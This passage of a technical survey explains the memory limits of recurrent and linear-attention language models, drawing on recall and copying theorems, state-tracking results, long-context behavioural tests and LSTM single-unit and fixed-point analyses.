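Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, finds the same run in the prompt and outputs the token that came next. This works unless some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For random strings, the probability of a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$, which is under 1% for 300 random letters and $n=5$. The network's width has to grow only with the logarithm of $L$, but its KV cache grows in proportion to $L$. The same counting argument applies to transformers, and they satisfy it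 by using more memory for longer strings.

### Recalling one item out of many

In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved that answering a question about a single fact takes nearly as much memory as copying the whole text when the question comes after the text. Their task is associative recall, in which a model reads $N$ key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and has to return that key's value.

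The proof uses a known result about communication. Alice has a string of $N$ bits and Bob has a position $i$. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at position $i$. Her message needs a number of bits proportional to $N$, even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time. If a recurrent model solves associative recall, Alice can write each position and its bit as a key-value pair, run the model over the pairs and send Bob the resulting state. Bob runs the model from that state with $i$ as the query and gets the bit. The state is the entire message, so it also needs a number of bits proportional to $N$.

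The order of the text matters because, if the query came before the pairs, a model could store the query and check each key against it, which takes very little memory. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it can't be used to predict how many pairs a particular model will handle.

### How loose the counting bound is

The recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B contains 4,718,592 numbers, or about 75.5 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits, so the state could in principle store about 4.8 million tokens, 18 times the longest text the model accepts. A vocabulary five times as large would reduce this only to 4.2 million.

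The counting argument therefore can't explain why recurrent models fail on much shorter texts. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that even 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold 2,000 tokens. The gap between capacity and performance is even larger in their own experiment. They trained a Mamba network to copy random letters, using 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 32 state entries per channel. Mamba layers double the width internally, so the state had about 1.6 million numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold more than five million letters. The network was trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and failed on strings only slightly longer.

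The counting argument applies even to a model that could use every bit pattern to encode a different history. Real recurrent layers have much less freedom because they write to and read from their state by fixed rules.

### The limit from overlapping keys

For keys of length one and purely additive writing, Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, write the result of reading with a stored key $k_j$ as

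$$S^\top k_j=v_j+\sum_{i\ne j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The sum is interference from the other pairs. In general, it is zero for every key only if all the keys are perpendicular to one another, and a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. A head with 128-number keys, as in Qwen3.5-2B, can therefore store at most 128 pairs without interference. If all 288 heads stored different pairs, they could hold 36,864 in total. The counting argument's limit of 4.8 million tokens is 131 times as large, because each pair includes a value of 128 numbers, or 2,048 bits, while a token can be identified with only 15.6 bits.

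Better update rules can help when keys overlap but are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Some state then returns every value exactly, as in the earlier two-key example. With more than $d$ keys, at least one key must be a weighted sum of the others, and its readout must be the same weighted sum of their readouts.

Oh and colleagues give an example with three keys in two dimensions, where $k_1=k_2+k_3$, such as the unit vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The correct answer is "No" for $k_1$ and "Yes" for the other two. Whatever the state contains, its readout for $k_1$ is the sum of its readouts for $k_2$ and $k_3$. If both of those give "Yes", their sum does too, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. Plain linear attention gets two wrong, while Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet get one wrong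 even with the best possible gates.

Attention can answer all three correctly. The query $k_1$ has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the other keys, and a sharp enough softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match. Oh and colleagues instead fix the problem by adding a second state that keeps a running average of earlier versions of the first. The layer sets the weights on the two states separately for each query, which breaks the linear relation.

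The limit of $d$ applies to exact recall. A language model only needs the right token to score higher than the rest, so it can tolerate some interference. Suppose one head with 128-number keys and values stores 300 random pairs by plain addition, and a decoder compares each readout with random value vectors for 50,000 tokens. The right token scores about 1 on average, and the best wrong one typically scores about 0.7. The head would usually return the correct token even though it holds more than twice as many pairs as it can recall exactly. Keys in real text are not random, and similar words may well get similar keys, which would make the interference worse.

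### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Some tasks that need almost no storage are still hard for recurrent models. Suppose five balls are in a row and the text lists swaps: ball 1 with ball 3, then ball 3 with ball 5, and so on. The balls can be in only 120 orders, so seven bits are enough to record the current one. The difficulty is computing the correct order after an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

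Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba can't do this for lists of every length. They assume a fixed number of layers, numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their size grows at most polynomially with the input length and their gates can check whether at least $k$ inputs are on. If the conjecture is true, $\mathsf{NC}^1$ also contains problems that require circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

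The proof starts from the unrolled recurrence, which multiplies each input by the transition matrices of all later steps. In S4, the product of these matrices is a power of one matrix, and in Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so their product can be computed by multiplying the diagonal entries separately. Circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product and add up the results. A fixed number of layers therefore needs only a fixed depth, which puts the whole model in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If S4 or Mamba could compose sequences of these permutations of every length, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would be equal, contrary to the conjecture.

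The same analysis had already put transformers in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so S4 and Mamba have no provable advantage over attention on this task. *M²RNN* (2026) specifies that the transformer result is for models that answer without a chain of thought, meaning they don't write out intermediate steps first. Simple recurrent networks can track the balls with one layer because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step.

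Tracking a chess position is equally hard if the text gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Merrill and colleagues proved this by finding a sequence of 12 moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. Python programs that swap variables and stories in which people trade coins can contain the same problem.

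The team also trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible outcomes, and measured how many layers each architecture needed to reach 90% accuracy at each sequence length. Recurrent networks needed only one layer for all three tasks at every length tested. For the two tasks in which the order of operations matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. One of those two tasks is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the theorem does not explain why it required more layers. Either these architectures cannot express everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, or a solution exists but training did not find it.

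### Parity and transitions of minus one

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A recurrent layer can compute it with a single number that starts at 0. It leaves the number unchanged when it reads a 0, and when it reads a 1 it applies

$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+1$$

The table shows what happens for a string of ones under three values of the transition $a$.

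| Ones read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a=0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.969 |
| $a=1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $a=-1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a transition of 0.5, the state approaches 2 as the network reads more ones, and rounding eventually makes odd and even counts look the same. A transition of 1 counts the ones, but the count eventually exceeds any fixed number of bits, and the network still has to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones. A transition of −1 makes the state alternate indefinitely between two values, one for odd counts and one for even counts.

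*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this argument to the eigenvalues of transition matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it keeps or reverses. A linear recurrent network of fixed precision cannot compute parity for strings of every length if the transition matrices in every layer have only real, nonnegative eigenvalues. This result covers DeltaNet, whose transition matrices are not diagonal and so fall outside Merrill and colleagues' theorem.

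The two theorems also assume different precision. Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length can store a count of the ones. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, likewise found that unbounded precision lets state-space models count, but that with fixed-width arithmetic, which deployed models use, they can recognise only regular languages, the patterns a machine with finitely many states can check.

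Grazzi and colleagues' remedy for DeltaNet is to double the write strength in its transition matrix, from $I-\beta kk^\top$ to $I-2\beta kk^\top$. Along the key's direction, the layer now multiplies old content by $1-2\beta$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. With $\beta=1$ and $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the matrix becomes

$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges the two entries of a vector. One update can thus carry out one swap of two balls exactly.

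The networks trained on bit strings of 3 to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of three DeltaNet runs scored 0.017 with the original range and 1.000 with the extended one. Extending the range raised Mamba's score from 0.000 to 1.000, and a transformer scored 0.022. On the task with five objects and only swaps, one DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully, while five layers with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. Mamba did poorly with either range, as the theory suggests, because its transitions are still diagonal.

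### Several swaps per token

A permutation that moves $k$ objects can require $k-1$ swaps, so reordering five balls can take four swaps. DeltaNet makes only one update per token. When Grazzi and colleagues gave each reordering as a single token, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before sequences reached 30 tokens. When they spread each reordering over four tokens, a five-layer extended DeltaNet worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 reorderings.

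*DeltaProduct* (2025) builds this into the architecture by making several delta-rule updates per token. With $n$ updates, the overall transition is the identity plus a matrix of rank at most $n$, so it can change the state along at most $n$ directions. More updates allow more complex transitions but take more computation. Grazzi and colleagues proved that networks with enough updates per token and enough layers can recognise any regular language, though in the worst case the number of layers their proof uses grows exponentially with the number of states to be tracked.

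Their construction also has to clear the state at some steps. A diagonal matrix can set the whole state to zero at once, while delta-type updates need one update for every dimension. Gated DeltaNet combines the two kinds of matrix, as does the design in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Linear recurrences remain weaker than nonlinear ones even with these changes. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) separates the two using graphs in which each node has at most one outgoing arrow. The problem is to decide whether following the arrows from one node leads to another. Nonlinear networks can solve it, but under standard conjectures they have a logarithmic overhead in parallel running time.

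### What the theorems leave open about trained models

A proof that a model cannot handle texts of every length does not show at what length it starts to fail. A list of swaps can be composed by combining neighbours in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For 262,144 swaps this takes 18 rounds, and Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers. If each layer could carry out one round, the model could handle every list that fits in its context without contradicting the theorem. Training may not produce such a solution, however.

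A proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it, and the solution may depend on conditions that real text doesn't meet. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that DeltaNet with the extended range learned to track permutations from traces of Python sessions, while transformers failed even when the traces revealed the state more often. It also argues that when updates are random or only partly visible, tracking the probabilities exactly requires a nonlinear step that linear recurrences lack. Its experiments use synthetic permutations, so they don't show how often ordinary code requires such tracking.

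Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Olmo Hybrid* that hybrid models, which combine attention with Gated DeltaNet, can express problems related to code evaluation that neither can express alone. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with negative eigenvalues, an option that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not use. The hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But on code it scored 17.1 after pretraining, against the transformer's 19.6, and 32.9 against 32.1 after the next training stage. Because the team replaced whole attention layers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues. The results do show that a model can have an advantage on formal problems about code without scoring higher on coding tests.

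Given these results, a Mamba model that correctly reports where a ball is after ten swaps may have learned a shortcut that works only for short lists of swaps. A probe that reads the ball's position from the state after those ten swaps would succeed whether or not the model uses a shortcut, so a researcher also has to test much longer lists.

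## What recall and copying tests show about forgetting

In a behavioural test, a researcher infers what a model remembers from its inputs and outputs alone. The researcher changes the earlier text, or asks for something that appeared in it, and checks how this affects the model's predictions. The method works on any architecture, so researchers can use it to compare recurrent models directly with transformers.

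### Distant context in LSTM language models

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) took LSTM language models trained in the usual way on news or Wikipedia text and altered the preceding words only at test time. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words.

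The models used about 200 tokens of context. Perplexity was within about 1% of its full-text value when the models saw only the last 150 tokens on news, or the last 250 on Wikipedia. Predictions of rare words improved with more than 200 tokens of context, while predictions of determiners such as "the" depended on only the last ten.

The LSTM used the order of words over a much shorter range than it used the words themselves. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on its predictions, but replacing those words with an unrelated passage did.

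Khandelwal and colleagues then looked at words whose only earlier appearances were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting those appearances raised perplexity on the words by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%, so the model apparently predicted these words mostly from the general topic. For words that had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting their earlier appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%, while deleting the distant text raised it by only about 3.5%.

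Some models also had a cache, which stored the LSTM's hidden state at each earlier word and raised the probability of words whose stored state resembled the current one. On Wikipedia text, removing the cache raised perplexity by 53% for words that had appeared only in distant text and by 32% for words that had appeared nearby. Attention plays a similar role in today's hybrids, supplying a growing list that the model can search for exact words.

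The percentages probably overstate how much the LSTMs needed the missing text, because the models were never trained on cut or shuffled passages. Cutting the context to 13 tokens raised perplexity by 25% in this study, but by only about 8% in an earlier one whose LSTM was trained with 13 tokens of context. An average over all words can also hide a memory failure that affects only a few of them.

### Associative recall in ordinary text

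In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) separated out the words that depend on recall. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data, some with attention and others with gated convolutions. Like S4, a gated convolution weights each earlier token by its distance, using weights fixed in training. It then multiplies the result by a gate computed from the input.

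The test for recall used pairs of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text but were rare in the training data. If "Tim Rice" appeared earlier, for example, a model that reads "Tim" again can predict "Rice" by recalling the first occurrence. The second tokens of these pairs made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention.

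The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters. BaseConv is a minimal gated convolution that Arora and colleagues built for the study.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
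| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |

RWKV, which can also run as a recurrent network, predicted the other tokens slightly better than attention did, so its whole deficit came from recall. The last two rows are stronger evidence that these models' weakness is recall. The models in both rows add attention to three layers, but only the one that applies it at tokens that had already appeared in the text closed most of the gap.

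These results came as a surprise because gated convolutions had already passed synthetic tests of associative recall. Those tests asked for only one value, at a fixed position, and drew on a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues replaced them with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which a model reads a list of pairs and then has to answer for several keys:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

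The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Any key may come up, in any order, so the model has to keep all five pairs until the questions begin. The distance between a value and its blank also varies. Not counting the arrow, it is eight positions for C, F and E, ten for A and sixteen for B.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on this task with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length. The gated convolution models needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy.

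The 82% figure applies to designs that predate Mamba. Their filters cannot adapt to the distance between a question and its answer, and BaseConv did better on MQAR when the researchers let its filters depend on the input. A model can therefore score low on MQAR because it cannot find the right pair or because its memory is too small.

### Copying and phone books

Jelassi and colleagues, whose counting argument bounds how much any fixed-size state can copy, also tested models that others had trained. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity.

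In the copying test, the prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete a third copy. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words in the passages made both families less accurate, and the largest Mamba's accuracy fell to zero at 300 tokens. Ordinary sentences are partly predictable, so a model can reconstruct some words without having stored them, and its accuracy in copying natural text overstates how much of the text its state contains.

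In the phone-book test, each model read a list of made-up names and numbers and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba. As with copying, the larger Mamba models have enough bits in their state for contexts of this kind, so capacity alone doesn't explain the failure. Similarly, when the models answered questions about real paragraphs, Mamba matched Pythia on short paragraphs, but its performance declined faster as they got longer.

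Jelassi and colleagues also trained small models to find a given run of tokens in a random string and return what came after it. When given the run after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens seen in training, but they succeeded at all the longer lengths tested when given the run first. As in the associative-recall proof, the memory needed depends on whether the query comes before or after the text to be searched.

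Test results can sometimes show how a model does a task, as well as where it fails. A transformer trained to copy random strings stayed accurate when researchers inserted repeated runs of up to four tokens, but became less accurate when the runs reached five. We would expect this if the network finds its place by matching roughly the last five tokens.

### Failure beyond the training length

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how Mamba-2 handles texts longer than those it was trained on. They hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler text and asked for it at the end. The public Mamba-2 models were trained on passages of about 8,000 tokens. Within that length, all but the smallest found the passkey almost every time. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models' accuracy was poor or zero.

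Mamba-2 often failed to find a passkey even when it was near the end of the text. A model whose memory simply decays should still find it there, so the failures suggest that older content was interfering with newer content. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to forget.

The gates support this explanation. In one layer of a Mamba-2 model, three of the first eight heads kept the first token at more than 99.7% of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. If that decay rate stayed constant, the half-life would be at least 1.8 million tokens, more than 200 times the training length. Past the training length, the values in some heads' states also spread out sharply, mainly because of a few extreme channels.

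Chen and colleagues tried several remedies that need no further training. One multiplied each decay by 0.9999 and each write by 0.75. Another kept only the last $w$ tokens by subtracting what remained of the older ones:

$$S_t^{(w)}=S_t-(\alpha_t\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{t-w+1})\,S_{t-w}$$

Both reduced the loss on long texts. LongMamba, an existing method that shrinks Mamba's step size, also reduced this loss, but it retrieved almost no passkeys correctly.

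The subtraction is the most informative of the three because it removes old content without changing how the layer weights recent tokens. Scaling the decays and writes changes two things at once, and both that method and LongMamba made predictions on short texts worse. LongMamba's smaller step size weakens the writes but also slows the decay, so its improvement can't come from faster forgetting. Part of the problem may be that the numbers in the state are too large.

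Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to training that never required the models to forget. If the state has room for everything in an 8,000-token passage, keeping it all does no harm during training. They trained a model from scratch on 512-token passages and tested it throughout training. Early on, the model could find passkeys in longer texts, but that ability declined with further training, while accuracy within 512 tokens improved.

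Training on longer passages worked better, and models with larger states needed longer passages. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line relating state size to the minimum training length at which a model's loss stayed under control for a million tokens. The line gives about 20,000 tokens for a state of 4.8 million numbers and about 62,000 for 12.9 million. The fit is very close but rests on at most five model sizes, and the line gives a negative length for the smallest, so it can't be a general law.

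After further training on long passages, the model with 12.9 million state numbers found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, over a thousand times the context that Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTMs used. The task requires recalling exact digits, so a recurrent state can hold more than the general topic of distant text. But the passkey stands out from repetitive filler, so a longer text adds little that the state has to store. The LSTM study instead measured how much distant text helped predict the next word in ordinary writing.

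Loss also predicts this kind of memory poorly. Chen and colleagues found that versions of a model with very similar loss could differ greatly at finding passkeys, and they reported results for the versions that did best on a passkey validation test. The near-perfect result therefore shows what this architecture can learn, but a typical training run may do worse.

### Gates, distractors and longer gaps

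*Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre et al., 2026) trained small transformers and recurrent models on the same tasks. Each sequence follows an artificial grammar in which many underlying states share the same visible symbol, so the model has to use earlier symbols to identify the current state.

A second task puts up to ten noise vectors between the symbols. A third inserts ordinary symbols that the grammar doesn't allow at that point, so the model can recognise them as distractors only from context. These distractors follow 10% of symbols in training and every symbol in the test. The table gives accuracy for the largest models (67 to 90 million parameters) and the size of one layer's recurrent state at the largest setting.

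| Model | No distractors | Noise | Misplaced symbols | State per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 50% | 41% | 35% | 105,000 |
| Gated linear attention | 75% | 68% | 50% | 52,000 |
| Mamba | 89% | 71% | 63% | 166,000 |
| Mamba-2 | 92% | 67% | 64% | 332,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87% | 76% | 57% | 210,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 87% | 74% | 61% | 210,000 |
| Transformer | 86% | 77% | 67% | grows with text |

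Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low scores to its lack of decay, which leaves it unable to forget quickly. They also credit the way Mamba's step size ties forgetting to writing. Gated linear attention, which sets its decay independently of its writes, did worse on all three tasks, except that it nearly tied with Mamba-2 on noise.

The comparison doesn't isolate these mechanisms, because state size varies too. Gated linear attention has the smallest state and Mamba-2 the largest, and Gated DeltaNet's state is twice the size of DeltaNet's. The larger states probably explain some of the differences.

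The transformer's lead is also narrow. Mamba-2 beat it when there were no distractors. With misplaced symbols, the transformer led Mamba-2 by 3 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of about 7 points over four runs. A fourth task tested models on gaps of up to 100 noise vectors after training them on gaps of at most ten. All of them got worse, but Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaProduct held up best, while the transformer fell rapidly towards chance.

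### Long-context benchmarks

Researchers who build larger hybrid models often test them on RULER, a synthetic benchmark from 2024. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) divides RULER's 13 tasks into four groups: finding planted items, tracking variables, aggregation and question answering. These groups place different demands on a fixed-size state. Finding one planted item resembles the passkey test, and finding one among many similar items is closer to MQAR. Aggregation includes picking out the most frequent words in a text, which a model could do with running counts alone. An average over all 13 tasks can therefore hide a serious weakness in exact recall.

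Test length also matters. *HydraHead* (2026) tests how well hybrids find planted items and averages the results for 16,000 and 32,000 tokens separately from those for 64,000 to 256,000, which lie beyond the lengths used in pretraining. Chen and colleagues' results show that a model with a large enough state can still fail on long texts because of its training, so it is useful to separate the two ranges.

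A task can also fail to distinguish between designs because small models are too weak to do it. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026), which tests models on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, leaves out variable tracking and one of the tasks with many similar items because only one model exceeded single-digit accuracy, and only barely. If attention-based and recurrent models all fail at a task, that isn't evidence of a limit specific to recurrent memory.

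### Three causes of a wrong answer

When a recurrent model gives the wrong phone number, it may never have written the number to its state, or later text may have overwritten it. The number may also still be there, but the model failed to retrieve it. In the simplest case, a layer should store the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and return it later:

| What went wrong | State | Query | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
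| The layer never wrote the value | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Later decay reduced it to 1% | (0.01, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| The layer used the wrong query | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Someone who sees only the output can't tell the first case from the third, although in the third the state contains exactly the right value.

The transformer in Bouhadjar and colleagues' gap test had this kind of retrieval failure. Its answers became little better than guesses, even though its cache still had an entry for every earlier symbol. The same could happen in a recurrent model, which has no list of entries to check.

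Changing the test can rule out some explanations. Jelassi and colleagues' models succeeded on long strings when the question came first and failed only when they had to keep the whole string until the question arrived, so string length alone can't have caused the failures. But we can't tell from the answers whether the right item was missing from the state or was present but mixed up with the others.

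A correct answer also does not prove that the recurrent state stored the information. The model may guess a predictable word without remembering it, which is why Arora and colleagues excluded common word pairs from their count. In a hybrid model, the answer may have come from the attention cache instead.

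## Single units and state dynamics in small trained networks

The state of a small network contains few enough numbers that researchers can record every one and change them one at a time, so they can check directly what the state contains. The best-known studies of single units appeared between 2015 and 2019 and concern LSTMs, which leading language models no longer use. Researchers still use the methods from these studies, though the measurements are now historical.

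### Cells for quotations, line length and sentiment

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel one character at a time. They then coloured the text by the value of a single cell. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Another was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the next newline, so its value indicated the position in the line. Others tracked comments, the conditions of "if" statements and the depth of indentation.

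The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training backpropagated errors over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

Colouring the text shows that a cell's value follows a pattern, but not that the network uses the cell. The team also counted how often each forget gate exceeded 0.9, and called cells whose gates almost always did so nearly perfect integrators. That threshold is too low to establish long memory, since a cell whose gate stays at 0.9 loses half its stored value in 6.6 characters.

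In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews byte by byte, without sentiment labels. When they fitted classifiers to its final state on film reviews, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. A value of 1 produced positive reviews and a value of −1 produced negative ones, though some of the negative reviews included positive sentences.

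The unit therefore encodes sentiment, and the network uses it. But other units could carry the same information. A classifier gains little from extra copies of the same information, so such copies could exist even though the gap between 92.30% and 92.88% is small. Removing the unit would test whether the network depends on it.

### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, systematically tested how single units affect subject-verb agreement in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the model has to choose "greet" over "greets" even though the nearest noun is singular. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.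 Guessing would score 50%.

| Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |

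"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. Only removing one of these two units consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance. On a test set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so researchers who tested only natural sentences could have missed it.

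The two units use their gates to keep the subject's grammatical number. Between the subject and the verb, their forget gates stay near 1 and their input gates near 0, so later nouns can't overwrite the stored value. A third unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops sharply afterwards. It has exceptionally strong weights to the gates of both number units, and while active it pushes their forget gates open and their input gates shut.

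The network also encodes number across many other units, but these track the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on these units' activity at the subject, and its predictions were almost perfectly reversed after a second noun with the opposite number. Removing ten of these short-range units damaged performance on the easy sentences, where removing unit 776 or unit 988 had made little difference.

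The two long-range units almost always stored the subject's number correctly, even when the network predicted the wrong verb form, so an error doesn't mean that the network has lost that information. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfere, but they did not test this.

### Fixed points and time constants

A network can also spread a quantity over many units, so that none of them shows it clearly. Fixed-point analysis, which Sussillo and Barak published in 2013, looks for directions in the whole state instead. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. If the network's update is $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$, the first step is to search for states that minimise

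$$q(h)=\frac1N\lVert h-F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units and the input is zero. The search starts from many states that the network visits on real data, and the researcher keeps those where $q$ ends up very close to zero.

The next step is to approximate the update near each of these points by a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t\approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1}+J_{\text{in}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point. The entry of $J$ in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much a small change in unit $j$ now changes unit $i$ at the next step, and $J_{\text{in}}$ measures the same for a small change in the input.

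Finally, the eigenvalues of $J$ give the network's time scales. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the deviation by $\lambda$, so it falls to 37% of its size after

$$\tau=\left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the deviation never shrinks.

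Consider a network with two units and

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The sum of the two units stays the same at every step, and their difference halves. Suppose "great" adds 2 to the first unit, "awful" subtracts 2 from it, and other words add nothing.

| Word read | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
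| film | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| awful | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.5 |
| plot | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.75 |

The sum is a running total of positive and negative words. If "awful" came first and "great" second, the sum would still end at 0, but the difference would end at 0.75 instead of −0.75. So the difference briefly retains which word came last.

Without input, any state in which the two units are equal stays where it is, and every other state moves towards one of these. After "great" alone, for example, the network settles at (1, 1). Such a line of resting states is called a line attractor, and the position along it is the memory. Each unit keeps only 75% of its own value per step, so alone it would have a half-life of 2.4 steps, but together the two units hold the total indefinitely.

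### A running total in sentiment classification

Different kinds of recurrent network can learn nearly the same solution to a task. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds, including LSTMs and GRUs, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The team found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the weights that produce the answer.

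Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to the end.

The same arrangement appeared across the four architectures and three sets of reviews, although one simple recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so moving the state along the curve changes the answer directly.

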